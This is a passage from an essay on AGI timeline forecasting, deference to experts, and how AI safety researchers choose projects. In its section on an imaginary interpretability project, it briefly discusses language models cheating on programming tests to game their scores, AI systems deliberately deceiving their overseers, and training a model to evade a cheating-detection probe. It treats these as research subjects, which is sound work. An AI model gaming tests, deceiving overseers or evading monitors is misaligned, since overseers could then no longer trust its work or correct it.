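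Ruth adds her own assumptions. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and she expects this to continue as long as compute grows as it has. She will count a system as AGI when it can reliably do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. METR's figure for Mythos in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, so the horizon has to double a little over nine times, which takes about five and a half years at that rate.

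Later that year, both researchers hear that a relevant trend has slowed. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

Ruth first checks whether her model depends on this trend. The model depends on the compute that companies use for training and experiments, and chip sales are only indirect evidence of that. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. But training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever, so she works out what would happen if growth in the compute her model depends on slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Its exponential growth rate would fall by 37%, so the horizon would double every 11 months and AGI would arrive in early 2035.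 She still expects AGI within ten years, but with much less room for error. If the growth rate halved, she would have to give up the forecast.

She can also ask what might make up for the missing compute. Whitfill and his co-authors' main model assumes that a shortage of researchers does not hold back algorithmic progress, but an appendix adds research labour to the model. Suppose compute accounts for three quarters of the horizon's growth and labour for the rest. If compute growth halves while AI systems that do research make labour grow twice as fast, the horizon still grows at 87.5% of its old rate.

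| Growth of compute from May 2026 | Horizon doubles every | Ruth's date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 7 months | Late 2031 |
| Falls from 4.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year | 11 months | Early 2035 |
| Halves | 14 months | Spring 2037 |
| Halves, but research labour grows twice as fast | 8 months | Mid-2032 |

These dates depend on Ruth's assumptions, and she knows that the weakest is the time horizon she thinks AGI requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a company preferred it to its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If a horizon of one working month were enough for AGI, Ruth's first date would move from late 2031 to autumn 2029.

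Omar hears the same news about chips. He can't tell from his belief whether the date should move by six months, by five years or not at all. His best option is to wait for the forecaster to say something, which can work well. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably happen in 2027. Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Omar could have adopted the new forecast that day without understanding it, and been less than three months out of date.

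Omar is worse off when he needs an answer the forecaster hasn't given. Suppose a government official asks him whether limits on chip sales would delay AGI. He has to find someone else to ask, whereas Ruth can say that they would delay it by years if compute is the bottleneck, and by much less if AI researchers can make up for missing chips. The November estimate makes her take the second possibility more seriously.

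Two forecasters can also give the same date for different reasons, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* illustrates. One person may expect AGI late because they think AI will improve slowly on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Another may expect fast improvement but think that benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. If AI does better on benchmarks than expected, the first person should bring their date forward, while the second has much less reason to. Someone who copied the date from one of them without the reasons can't tell whether to change it.

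People who forecast from their own model of a question can still be wrong, but the model helps them learn from their mistakes. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own predictions. In August 2025 he had estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He found two mistakes in his earlier forecasts. He had often assumed a rate of progress halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and he had overlooked that, on the curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He corrected both, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Someone who had borrowed the 32% estimate without his reasoning would have learned that it was wrong, but not how to improve the next forecast.

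The search for a mistake can fail, though. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and his colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of as much acceleration as they inferred in November. They listed several parts of the model that might be at fault but could not reach a firm conclusion.

### Why Omar might stop reading

New information is useful for a decision only if it could change the decision. Omar has decided to believe whatever his forecaster believes, so if he reads a new paper about algorithms, his estimate of when AGI will arrive won't change, whatever the paper contains. TsviBT thinks people half-notice this and look for less information. If TsviBT is right, Omar will gradually become worse at judging whether the forecaster has missed something, and eventually at choosing a better forecaster.

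TsviBT gives no evidence for this beyond its plausibility, and it doesn't have to happen. Omar might keep reading out of curiosity, or to check up on the forecaster. TsviBT also describes a kind of deference that has the opposite effect, in which a person treats a trusted opinion as a challenge to investigate. One commenter on his post defers in this way about what is worth investigating. When someone they trust is confident of something surprising, the commenter makes a note to look into whatever that person looked into, and leaves their own model unchanged in the meantime.

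Even someone who already has a model can lose it by deferring. A commenter on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) describes a person with a rough model who meets someone cleverer with a different estimate, discards the model, and adopts that estimate. The person's estimate may now be slightly better, but they no longer have a model to update when new evidence arrives. Keeping an independent impression separate from an all-things-considered view should prevent this, but the commenter finds that the two tend to merge over time.

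### Copying a belief that nobody holds

So far Omar has known what his forecaster thinks. People often have to guess what someone else thinks, and TsviBT warns that they may end up with a belief that person never held.

In April 2025 a forecasting group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Many readers concluded that its authors were confident about that year. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had made this mistake. The scenario used the year that seemed most likely, but the most likely year can still be fairly unlikely. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. A reader who deferred to them because of the title would have expected AGI a year earlier than Kokotajlo and four years earlier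 than Lifland, and with far more certainty than either.

Even a number that someone states openly may differ a little from what they believe. In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, a post on AI forecasts, one forecaster roughly follows Lewis's recommendation and usually reports probabilities close to their independent impression. Their median date is somewhat later once they account for other people's opinions.

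TsviBT has a more general worry about inferring beliefs from actions. A researcher's theory may be subtle, but when she acts on it she also relies on habits and rough assumptions. Suppose she thinks interpretability will help only if it can detect deception, and she doubts that it can, but she still hires interpretability researchers and tells students to learn the methods. A student who watches her may conclude that interpretability will make AI safe. If he later finds a problem with that idea, he may hesitate to rethink it because he believes he would be contradicting her.

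When a commenter asked him to explain, TsviBT pointed to the history of chemistry. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. On that theory, a flame in a closed jar goes out because the air can't absorb any more phlogiston. On the modern theory, it goes out because the oxygen runs low. A chemist who held either theory would put a lid on a burning pan, so nobody could tell which one she held by watching her put out fires. To tell the theories apart, chemists had to work out further consequences, such as whether a metal should become heavier or lighter when it burns.

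People also sometimes want to appear to believe things that they don't. TsviBT thinks this can go wrong in two ways for someone who defers to them. The deferrer may be fooled into sincerely adopting the belief, or may copy only the performance, talking as if the belief were true without making any plans based on it.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear what probability Anthropic attached to this prediction. Some statements, such as "we expect", sounded like more than 50%, but others didn't. A newcomer who defers to Anthropic on this has to guess the probability herself.

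TsviBT advises people to keep track of whether they are believing what a person has said, believing what that person's actions seem to imply, or copying a pose. He also wants them to give substantial weight to what they expect from facts they can see for themselves. The first part of this advice is fairly easy to follow. A reader of *AI 2027* could have looked up the authors' median dates, and the student could have asked the researcher what she thought. These problems come more from careless deference than from deference itself. The lack of detail is harder to fix, because Omar can know exactly what his forecaster believes and still not know what to make of a change in chip sales.

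### Marking the steps one has not checked

Two years before TsviBT made his list, Buck Shlegeris proposed a partial remedy. He had first accepted the case for AI safety research on roughly the argument that superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knows how to choose a good goal for one, so working that out may be valuable. He later saw that the argument skipped over several objections. AI might become powerful gradually, which would make extinction less likely. Some other technology or disaster might transform the world first. It might also be too early for useful research, because nobody yet knew how AGI would work.

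Shlegeris thinks all three objections have fairly good answers, and ten years later he still accepted the conclusion. He doesn't regret believing it so quickly. He thinks his mistake was not noticing that he had only the equivalent of a proof sketch, which indicates why a theorem should be true but leaves out the details.

Shlegeris lists four things that go wrong when people don't know which steps of an argument they have left out. They reason badly with the argument and about it, because they only seem to understand it. They repeat it in conversations without knowing whether it is relevant. They may not realise that an objection they hear should change their minds. When someone questions them, they look arrogant and careless, which also reflects badly on their community. Shlegeris says he is particularly guilty of the last.

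His remedy comes from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who wants to prove a statement C might plan to prove A, then that A implies B, then that B implies C. To find out whether the plan works before filling in the details, she can write the word "sorry" in place of each missing proof:

```
theorem goal : C := by
  have a : A := sorry
  have ab : A → B := sorry
  have bc : B → C := sorry
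  exact bc (ab a)
```

Lean confirms that the three steps would together prove C, and warns her that the proof still contains a "sorry". She can then replace the "sorrys" one at a time, often by breaking a step into smaller steps with their own "sorrys".

Shlegeris suggests treating a question such as whether to work on AI safety in the same way. A person may write "because Nick Bostrom says so" beside a step and go on believing it. Here is how a newcomer might set out a short argument that AI safety research is worth doing now:

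| Step | Why she believes it | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will probably match people at nearly all intellectual work within 20 years. | Sorry: she trusts forecasters. | How fast time horizons grow, and how much AI speeds up AI research |
| 2. Nothing else will transform the world first. | Sorry: she hasn't looked into it. | Progress in copying human brains onto computers, or a rising risk of nuclear war |
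| 3. Training could give such systems goals that their developers didn't intend. | She has run a small experiment in which a model learned to game its score. Sorry for anything more capable. | Whether models game their training more or less as they improve |
| 4. Developers won't fix this in time without more research. | Sorry: a researcher she respects told her. | Whether dangerous behaviour appears first in weaker systems, and whether companies then manage to remove it |
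| 5. Research on today's systems will still apply to those later ones. | Sorry: she hasn't looked into it. | Whether methods developed on one generation of models work on the next |

Steps 2, 4 and 5 deal with the objections that Shlegeris originally missed. The newcomer can use the table to work out how the November news that AI is speeding up AI research affects the argument. The news makes step 1 more likely. It also supports step 4, because developers would have less time to fix problems, and step 5, because AGI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems. It has little bearing on step 3. If she then heard Shah argue that researchers will see problems coming, she would know that he was disputing step 4, and that she was relying on only one person's word for that step.

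Shlegeris points out that an argument about the world isn't quite like a proof. A single false step ruins a proof, but AI safety research might still be worth doing even if step 2 of the argument for it turned out to be doubtful. He usually prefers to weigh many separate arguments, and he often changes his mind about one of them while his overall view changes slowly.

### What the map leaves out

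Suppose Omar makes a map like this for his forecast. Beside "compute will keep growing quickly" he writes "sorry: my forecaster thinks so". When he hears about chip sales, he knows that the news matters, that it should make his date later, and what to ask. He also has more reason to read about compute, since what he finds could change his forecast. But he can't work out from the map whether the delay is one year or five, or what chip limits would achieve. For that he would have to learn something like Ruth's formula. The map restores much of his lost motivation and some of his lost ability to respond to evidence, but it does little to help him decide what to do.

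Omar's table can also be wrong about where the gaps are. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step unless the mathematician marks the gap, but nobody checks the table. Omar may leave out a step, as Shlegeris did at first, or count one as checked when he has only heard someone clever explain it. Under Clarke's post, the same commenter warned that people who hear a technical reason for a forecast often think they are responding to the reason when they are using it as an excuse to defer. Clarke replied that he had done this many times.

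People may also be tempted to claim more understanding than they have. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke and McCaffary (2023) asked 91 forum users whose views on timelines they relied on most. One of the two most common answers was the respondent's own independent impression. This surprised one commenter, who suspected that people think it is cool to have an inside view. Clarke and McCaffary admitted that they had no clear boundary between deferring and having an independent impression, and that respondents may have drawn it in different places. Someone who had spent months on a model like Ruth's might have given the same answer as someone who had spent half an hour putting his own numbers into another person's model.

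## What a researcher's own model does during a project

A researcher in the middle of a project usually has no expert to defer to. She has to decide whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug, which of ten possible experiments to run next, and when to give up, and nobody else has seen her data. Nanda wants an inside view to guide these small daily decisions, and they are the strongest argument for forming one. The argument doesn't require her to be wiser than the experts, because they have no opinion on most of these decisions.

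Nanda (2025) writes in *My Research Process* that researchers have limited time and many possible ways to spend it, so how a project turns out depends on what they prioritize. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, the first post in the same series, he separates strategic choices, such as when to abandon a direction, from tactical ones, such as what to do next. Both require research taste. A later part of *My Research Process* extends taste beyond picking a good problem, which people mostly associate it with, to telling an interesting anomaly from noise and designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses.

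### One project, step by step

Hanna, an imaginary interpretability researcher, wants to know whether a language model's internal activity reveals when it is cheating, for example by making a programming test pass without solving the problem. She collects 2,000 of the model's answers, half of them cheats, and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the internal activity whether the model is cheating. The probe is right 95% of the time.

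She could write this up as a success. But she has a rough model of such networks, in which the first layer does little more than look up the words and later layers combine them into more abstract ideas. If the probe is really detecting cheating, it should do badly on the first layer. She tries it there, and it is right 93% of the time.

The result surprises her only because her model had ruled it out. She also uses her model to decide where to look, since a probe on the first layer can learn little except which words are present. She reads a few dozen answers and finds that the cheating ones use the word "test" far more often. After she rebuilds the data so that both kinds of answer use much the same words, the probe's accuracy falls to 54% on the first layer, close to chance, and to 81% on the middle layers.

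Hanna's probe can still separate honest answers from cheating ones using the language model's middle layers, but she doubts that it is detecting cheating. The model cheats mostly on problems it can't solve, so the probe may have learned to recognise hard problems. She gathers hard problems that the model solved honestly, because collecting more data, training a larger probe or repeating the work on a second language model wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. The probe labels three quarters of these honest solutions as cheating.

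So Hanna's cheating detector mostly detects difficulty. Someone who treated the network as a black box might have spent the same weeks raising the detector's accuracy from 95% to 97%. Her model of networks is crude and may be wrong in places, but she used it to choose which check to run first and to work out what a strange result would mean.

### Two explanations for a failed training run

John Wentworth makes a similar case in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*. A LARP is a live-action role-playing game. He thinks people who feel like impostors are usually right, because most people in most fields are playing the part of an expert without much idea of what works and why.

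Wentworth's example of a researcher who understands the obstacle he faces is Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning. One of Bengio's papers is about recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. During training, corrections pass backwards through all the steps. If each step shrinks a correction by a tenth, then after 100 steps it is about 38,000 times smaller, and the network learns almost nothing from the start of the sequence. If each step enlarges the correction, it grows far too large. The paper proposes a design that avoids both problems. Wentworth argues that nobody would find this design by trying random ideas, so the researchers must have known what the obstacle was.

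He contrasts this with the median person in machine learning, who in his view fiddles with a black box and sees what works. He compares the two to people walking around a dark room. The median person remembers each spot where he bumped into something, while the researcher with a model realises that he has found a wall and stops walking into the rest of it.

Wentworth's clearest example, in the comments, compares two explanations for why training a network might go badly. In both, training is described as a walk downhill across a landscape. Each position is one setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the height is the network's error. At each step, the training program calculates which way the ground slopes and moves a short way down.

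One explanation is that training is stuck in a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at nearby points but well above the lowest possible. Someone who believes this can restart training from other random starting points and see whether it goes better, but the explanation alone gives them little else to try.

The other explanation is that training is in a long, narrow valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. Mathematicians describe such a valley as badly conditioned. Its condition number is the steepest curvature of the ground divided by the gentlest, so a round bowl scores 1. A simple valley with a condition number of 100 has the height

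½ × (100x² + y²)

where x is the distance from the middle of the valley and y is the distance still to go along it. If the program moves by s times the slope, each step multiplies x by (1 − 100s) and y by (1 − s). Above s = 0.02, x grows and training goes out of control. At s = 0.019, x changes sign at every step, so the walker zigzags from side to side, while y shrinks by only 1.9%. It takes about 240 steps for y to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. In a round bowl, a single step of the right size would reach the bottom.

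Someone who suspects a valley has several different tests available:

- They can estimate the condition number, which doesn't require working out the curvature in every direction.
- They can look for the zigzag in the record of past steps.
- They can switch to a method suited to narrow valleys, such as conjugate gradient, which would reach the bottom of the valley above in two steps.

The valley explanation also predicts that these tests will agree. The model is gears-level because evidence against it would change Wentworth's mind about other things too. For example, if the condition number turns out to be ordinary, or unrelated to how well training goes, he would change his mind about how far a popular mathematical approximation of training applies.

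Wentworth's valley model also explains why hollows should rarely be the problem. A hollow has to curve upwards in every direction, and a large network has millions of directions. As a rough illustration, if each of only 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, a level spot would be a hollow about once in 10³⁰ cases. Wentworth doesn't claim that the valley model is correct, but he argues that even a wrong general model lets a person try things systematically and work out what a failure implies for other cases.

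### How many researchers work this way

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, asked Wentworth what he had seen that made him think the median person in machine learning lacked such models. Wentworth answered that it was mostly a general impression from years of dealing with people in the field, supported by course syllabuses, papers, blog posts and CVs. One online course he had looked at, for example, taught students to build standard networks but apparently not to work out why a new one was failing. This is weak evidence, and a course for beginners shows little about researchers. A commenter, Tao Lin, pointed out that the median depends heavily on who is counted, and thought that most researchers at OpenAI and similar companies understood deep learning about as well as Bengio.

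Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, who had been to ICML, a large machine learning conference, thought that well over 5% of the papers there rested on deep models. Wentworth agreed and guessed 10–20%. Kwa's more serious objection was his suspicion that researchers do have models but trust experiments more, and that they may be right to. His example was TRPO and PPO, two methods for training AI systems by reward, both designed to keep any single update from changing the system too much. TRPO has the better mathematical justification, but PPO works better. Wentworth replied that, whatever their mathematical justification, someone could invent these methods only after realising that oversized updates were the problem, and that a person trying random fixes would probably never realise this.

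The hardest case for Wentworth came from Nathaniel Monson, who had attended a leading machine learning professor's group meetings for about six months. The professor almost always asked whether the group could get a model to do something, or what would happen if they changed the training. When Monson proposed finding out why something happened, the professor wasn't interested, because the answer wouldn't let them get anything new out of the model. The professor thought a general theory of neural networks was too hard. Monson still considered him an exceptionally good researcher, and compared him to a naturalist who studies how animals behave rather than a biologist who studies their anatomy.

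Wentworth's post gives a partial answer. His grandfather, an estate agent, did well for decades without knowing that customers came to him because he was active in town politics. When he withdrew from politics in old age, business slowed and he didn't know why. For most of his career he hadn't needed to know, because he could see from his income that what he was doing worked. Wentworth accepts that people without models can make most of the progress in a field with good feedback and plenty of easy discoveries. The professor's field has both. If he wants an AI model to do something new, he can see within days whether it does.

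Some AI safety research also gives good feedback, such as work on reducing how often a chatbot flatters its users. Hanna's research doesn't, because her probe had excellent accuracy while detecting the wrong thing. The worse the feedback, the more a researcher needs a model she can use to recognize when a good number is misleading.

The professor must also choose among thousands of possible changes to the training, and he presumably does so using research taste without an explicit theory. Nanda describes his own taste while exploring as a gut feeling of excitement or boredom. The argument from small decisions shows that researchers need good judgement of their own, which can come from an explicit model or from long experience.

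Building a model also takes time. When an experiment fails mysteriously, Wentworth advises collecting as much information as possible and debugging until one knows exactly what went wrong. A commenter who delivers software to deadlines replied that having a crashed program try again is often quicker and may serve the employer just as well. He picks only a few subjects at a time to understand deeply.

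### Letting an AI choose the experiments

Others can sometimes make these decisions for a researcher. A newcomer may have a mentor to ask, and since 2026 AI systems have become good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill separately from the ability to write code. The person or AI being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent always ran the experiments. Each of the eight AI research tasks had a score to maximise and allowed 40 hours of computing time on one powerful chip. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

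Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1, and an attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. On a project with a clear score and quick results, a researcher deciding which experiment to run next may now do better to ask an AI than to rely on her own taste.

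TasteVal gave every participant the problem and the score, though, whereas Hanna had to discover that her score was measuring the wrong thing. An AI might well have suggested her first-layer check, but it would probably be less help in deciding whether cheating detectors were worth building. The AI system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose its own questions and wrote finished papers on them. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty, and the system's developers concluded that such systems most needed to improve at asking questions that matter.

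Judging safety research seems to be harder still. Anthropic's TASTE test has 92 pairs of safety research proposals, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time, while the best AI model in August 2026 agreed 60% of the time. Even the experienced researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, before they discussed their scores and set aside the less confident ones.

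### Knowing the subject and knowing the danger

So far, Hanna has used only a model of how neural networks represent things. She hasn't needed a view on how AI might cause a catastrophe. But Nanda warns that a good model of the subject doesn't ensure that research will make catastrophe less likely. Hanna could build an excellent cheating detector that no company used, or one that failed on any system clever enough to hide what it was doing.

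She also needs a model of the danger, but only for decisions it would change. It would have made no difference to her check on the first layer. If she now has time for one more study, she could improve the probe until it distinguishes cheating from difficulty, or she could train a language model to evade the probe and see how quickly it succeeds. Both would make good papers, but which is more useful depends on what the main danger is, and she can't learn that from her data. If she thinks it comes from systems that cut corners because training rewarded it, she should improve the probe. If she thinks it comes from systems that deliberately deceive their overseers, she should test whether the probe can be evaded, since a probe that such a system can evade may be worse than none.

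A project might contain hundreds of tactical decisions and only a handful of strategic ones, but those few can determine whether the work is useful. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how their project, if it went as well as possible, would make powerful AI systems easier to align. The researcher hadn't really thought about it. Shlegeris believes that not having thought about it makes a person's work less useful, though he doesn't say how this project turned out. The researcher may have been carrying out a plan that a supervisor had thought through carefully. Somebody on a project needs to be able to answer Shlegeris's question, but not everyone does.

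Many newcomers apparently can't answer it. Dave Banerjee, whom IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists as a research associate at that institute and a research manager at ERA, another organisation that runs fellowships, wrote in 2026 about his one-to-one conversations with roughly 75 fellows on five programmes. He thinks a large fraction of fellows could not do any of the following:

- explain step by step at least one way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe
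- predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question
- write down their own account of the danger and notice where they got stuck or were deferring

Banerjee says the description more or less fits him too. He blames the programmes more than the people. A fellowship lasts 8 to 12 weeks, the mentor usually has an agenda already, and future employers can see a finished paper but not a better understanding. Fellows may also be embarrassed to admit that they don't know why AI would be dangerous, so the most confused are the least likely to mention it.

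Banerjee draws on career chats, feedback on research and casual conversations rather than a survey, and he gives no counts. He warns that he met mostly people working on AI governance and is less sure about technical researchers. His conversations suggest that the gap is common, but he doesn't compare the work of fellows who understood the danger with that of fellows who didn't, so we can't tell how much harm the gap does.

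To explain the harm, he contrasts AI safety with chemistry. A chemist can do useful work without a deep account of why chemistry matters, because the field is mature and its open questions are fairly clear. In AI safety the basic questions are unsettled and feedback is terrible, so someone who can't say why alignment is hard can't tell whether their project matters. This argument is convincing for the choice between Hanna's two studies, but it applies much less to her day-to-day work, where an experiment could reveal her mistakes about as clearly as it could a chemist's.

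### Assumptions that no experiment in the project tests

TsviBT makes a stronger claim in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025). He thinks deference will probably stop people from contributing much to the hardest problems, and that deference on background questions does the most damage, because the answers determine what a person investigates. People often go years without questioning an assumption they took from others, and by then they have built a research career on it.

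Hanna's project has a background assumption of this kind, that what she learns from today's language models will apply to much more capable systems. If it is false, her experiments will still work. She will refine her probes, publish papers and develop better taste, but none of this will show her that the assumption is false. In the comments, TsviBT imagines Ancient Greeks who want to reach the moon. He compares most current alignment research to making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye, which could improve every year without bringing anyone closer to a rocket.

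He recommends testing assumptions like this with a game in which a person proposes a complete design for a safe AGI and then tries to find the fundamental reason it can't work. He suggests breaking about five proposals before moving on, and doing this five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. When an idea fails, the person should guess at a much broader lesson and then argue against that too. For example, someone who decides that a chess program is too simple to teach them about minds might ask whether the same is true of everything that isn't much like a mind. He also warns against asking "what even is alignment?" just because it is the easiest assumption to question, or as a way to avoid learning what other researchers have found.

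TsviBT says that this advice isn't the consensus and that he offers it without evidence or justification. His credentials are about ten years of working on the problem and some mentoring, with unknown success. He says nobody is close to a solution, so he can't point to anyone who succeeded by giving up deference. He also assumes that alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has done, and that ordinary science is too slow to solve it. Someone who agrees with Shah that researchers can already work on most of the underlying difficulties has much less reason to follow TsviBT's advice. But his reasoning about background questions doesn't depend on that pessimism, because a project can only correct the assumptions that its experiments test.

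### Whether understanding comes from doing research

One could reply to Banerjee and TsviBT that people should start doing research and let the understanding follow. Nanda's own views developed this way, and he tells newcomers not to hide away and think like monks. He suggests spending ten hours on a research idea, writing it up and seeing what people criticise. He compares forming an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes several years of work in one area, and thinks the question of whether AGI is an existential risk is much harder than most thesis topics. Banerjee partly agrees. He says many researchers get their best intuitions from doing research, and he wouldn't want a programme to produce thirty deeply confused people and no papers.

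This reply is strongest for models of the subject. Hanna will understand networks better after ten failed probes than after a year of reading about them, because each failure corrects her. Her experiments won't correct her ideas about the danger in the same way. Nanda's view of how interpretability might reduce risk became clearer at Anthropic, and he credited conversations with Olah and other colleagues as well as his research. He had also made a habit of asking every researcher he met how their work was supposed to help. He thinks it's about right to spend perhaps 10% of one's time on such questions over the long term, and more before a big decision.

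TsviBT has suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week investigating alignment from scratch. He doesn't know whether this has worked for any of them, except perhaps a few who ended up at MIRI, the research institute where he worked. He speculates that people usually adopt their employer's opinions and lose the motivation or spare energy to keep investigating.

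## Choosing a research direction while experts disagree

Adopting an employer's opinions can also be a sensible bet, even for someone who doubts them. In a toy example, Nanda imagines a world with ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. Leah, who is about to start a career in the field, can't tell which of them is right, so her all-things-considered view is that each has a 10% chance of being right. Nanda thinks Leah will still get much more research done if she picks one at random, fully adopts that person's views and works on their agenda.

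Leah would then work from assumptions that she thinks are 90% likely to be wrong. Her most accurate belief gives the ten researchers' views equal weight, but she can't plan an experiment with it. To plan one, she needs a working assumption, which she acts on in her research without being convinced it is true.

### When commitment beats dividing one's time

Nanda says that committing is much better in expected value, but this depends on how research responds to effort. Suppose exactly one of the ten agendas is right and work on the others is worth nothing. If Leah spends a share s of her effort on the right one, let it yield

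sᵃ

so that her whole effort would yield 1. If she commits to one agenda at random, she has a 10% chance of that 1, and her expected yield is 0.1. If she gives each agenda a tenth of her effort, the right one is certain to get its tenth, and she can expect 0.1ᵃ.

| a | Effect of doubling her effort on the right agenda | Commits to one | Splits ten ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Four times the yield | 0.1 | 0.01 |
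| 1 | Twice the yield | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the yield | 0.1 | 0.32 |

Nanda's conclusion therefore holds only if there are increasing returns to focus, meaning that twice the effort gives more than twice the result. If returns are diminishing, Leah should divide her effort among all the directions.

Research may have increasing returns because researchers take so long to become useful. Suppose Leah has a forty-year career and needs four years to learn any one agenda. If she commits to one agenda, she has 36 productive years and a 10% chance that they are on the right agenda, or 3.6 useful years on average. If she splits her career evenly between two, she spends eight years learning and expects 3.2 useful years. With ten, she spends her whole career learning and produces nothing.

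A slow start on each agenda isn't enough to justify focusing on one, though. If each agenda's best discoveries come early, so that its yield grows only with the square root of her productive years on it, Leah does best with five agendas at eight years each. Nanda's advice works if researchers keep getting better at an agenda for decades, or if later discoveries build on earlier ones. Mentoring is another reason to focus. Being able to ask Olah for advice made Nanda a much more effective interpretability researcher, and someone working on ten agendas would need a mentor for each.

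The example also assumes that Leah learns nothing along the way about which agenda is right or which suits her. Nanda's three internships let him find out before he committed. Suppose Leah learned from similar internships that she would get three times as much done on an agenda with a 10% chance of being right as on one with a 20% chance. She should then choose the first, and she can work this out without a theory of AI risk.

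### Multiplying borrowed probabilities

Leah might prefer to ask experts how likely each plan is to work and how much good it would do, average their answers to each question, and multiply the two averages. A commenter on *Ingroup Deference* (2023), a post by the economist Philip Trammell, used an example about money to show how this can go wrong. In the example, your own model gives a plan a 90% chance of earning $1,000, experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100, and you trust both equally.

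If you average the chances and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your model and $10 on the experts', which averages to $455.

The first calculation ignores that the plan's chance of working and its payoff both depend on whether your model is right. The plan has a 50% chance of working, and 45 of those 50 percentage points come from the case in which your model is right. So if the plan works, there is a 90% chance that your model is right about the payoff too. The expected payoff if the plan works is therefore 90% of $1,000 plus 10% of $100, or $910. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of success gives an expected value of $455.

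A research agenda's chance of success and the benefit if it succeeds are often connected in the same way. If neural networks represent their goals in a simple form, interpretability researchers are more likely to succeed in reading those goals, and companies could do more with the results. Someone who combines one expert's estimate of the chance of success with another's estimate of the benefit loses this connection, because each expert based both estimates on their own picture of the world.

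The mistake can also make a plan look too good. Richard Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, gives the example of a student applying to MIT. One worldview implies that she will probably get in and regret going, and another that she would love it but has almost no chance of getting in. If, for example, the first implies a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 points and the second a 10% chance of one worth 90, applying is worth 9 points under either. But averaging the probabilities and the values separately gives a 50% chance of 50 points, which is worth 25. Ngo thinks that people who defer usually average this way.

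The commenter drew a much larger conclusion, that deference doesn't make sense as a concept and that people should very rarely act on all-things-considered probabilities. Trammell replied by imagining an object sticking out of the ground that might be a treasure chest or a boulder. A chest would be easier to dig up, and only a chest is worth digging up. Anyone can account for this by multiplying the probability that the object is treasure by the chance of getting it out if it is, and then by its value. Both probabilities are ordinary all-things-considered ones. I think Trammell is right. The $455 also comes from ordinary probabilities, as long as the payoff is the one expected if the plan works.

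The commenter also suggested that defying a consensus makes a person more likely to be wrong but makes success more valuable, often to about the same degree. Another reader objected that a pilot gains very little from successfully making a landing that 99% of pilots consider unreasonable. The suggestion is more plausible for research, where a neglected idea can matter a great deal, but it isn't a general rule.

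A more serious weakness is that overconfident people tend to be overconfident about payoffs too. If you had predicted a payoff of $100,000 instead of $1,000, the average of the two expected values would be $45,005, and the experts' estimate would barely affect it. Ngo gives this as a reason not to average expected values either, since one person's enormous estimate can determine the result.

Choosing the plan that looks best makes this worse. Econlib's *How confident should you be* describes the winner's curse, in which the oil firm that wins an auction for drilling rights has probably overestimated the value of those rights. Similarly, if ten plans are all worth $100 and Leah's estimates are typically off by $50 in either direction, the plan she rates highest will look worth about $177 on average. If people who predict $1,000 usually earn $300, the plan in the commenter's example is worth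 only $140, about half what the faulty calculation gave.

Ngo would combine worldviews' recommendations instead of their probabilities. He imagines a parliament in which each worldview gets votes according to how useful its advice has been, and has the most influence over the decisions that matter most to it. A comment under *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* points out that alignment researchers' claims about the world contradict one another, but the policies that follow from them may be almost entirely consistent. For example, someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless and someone who thinks it is manageable might both fund better tests of whether AI systems deceive people. Ngo admits that it is hard to learn whose advice is good, because people follow only some of the advice they get.

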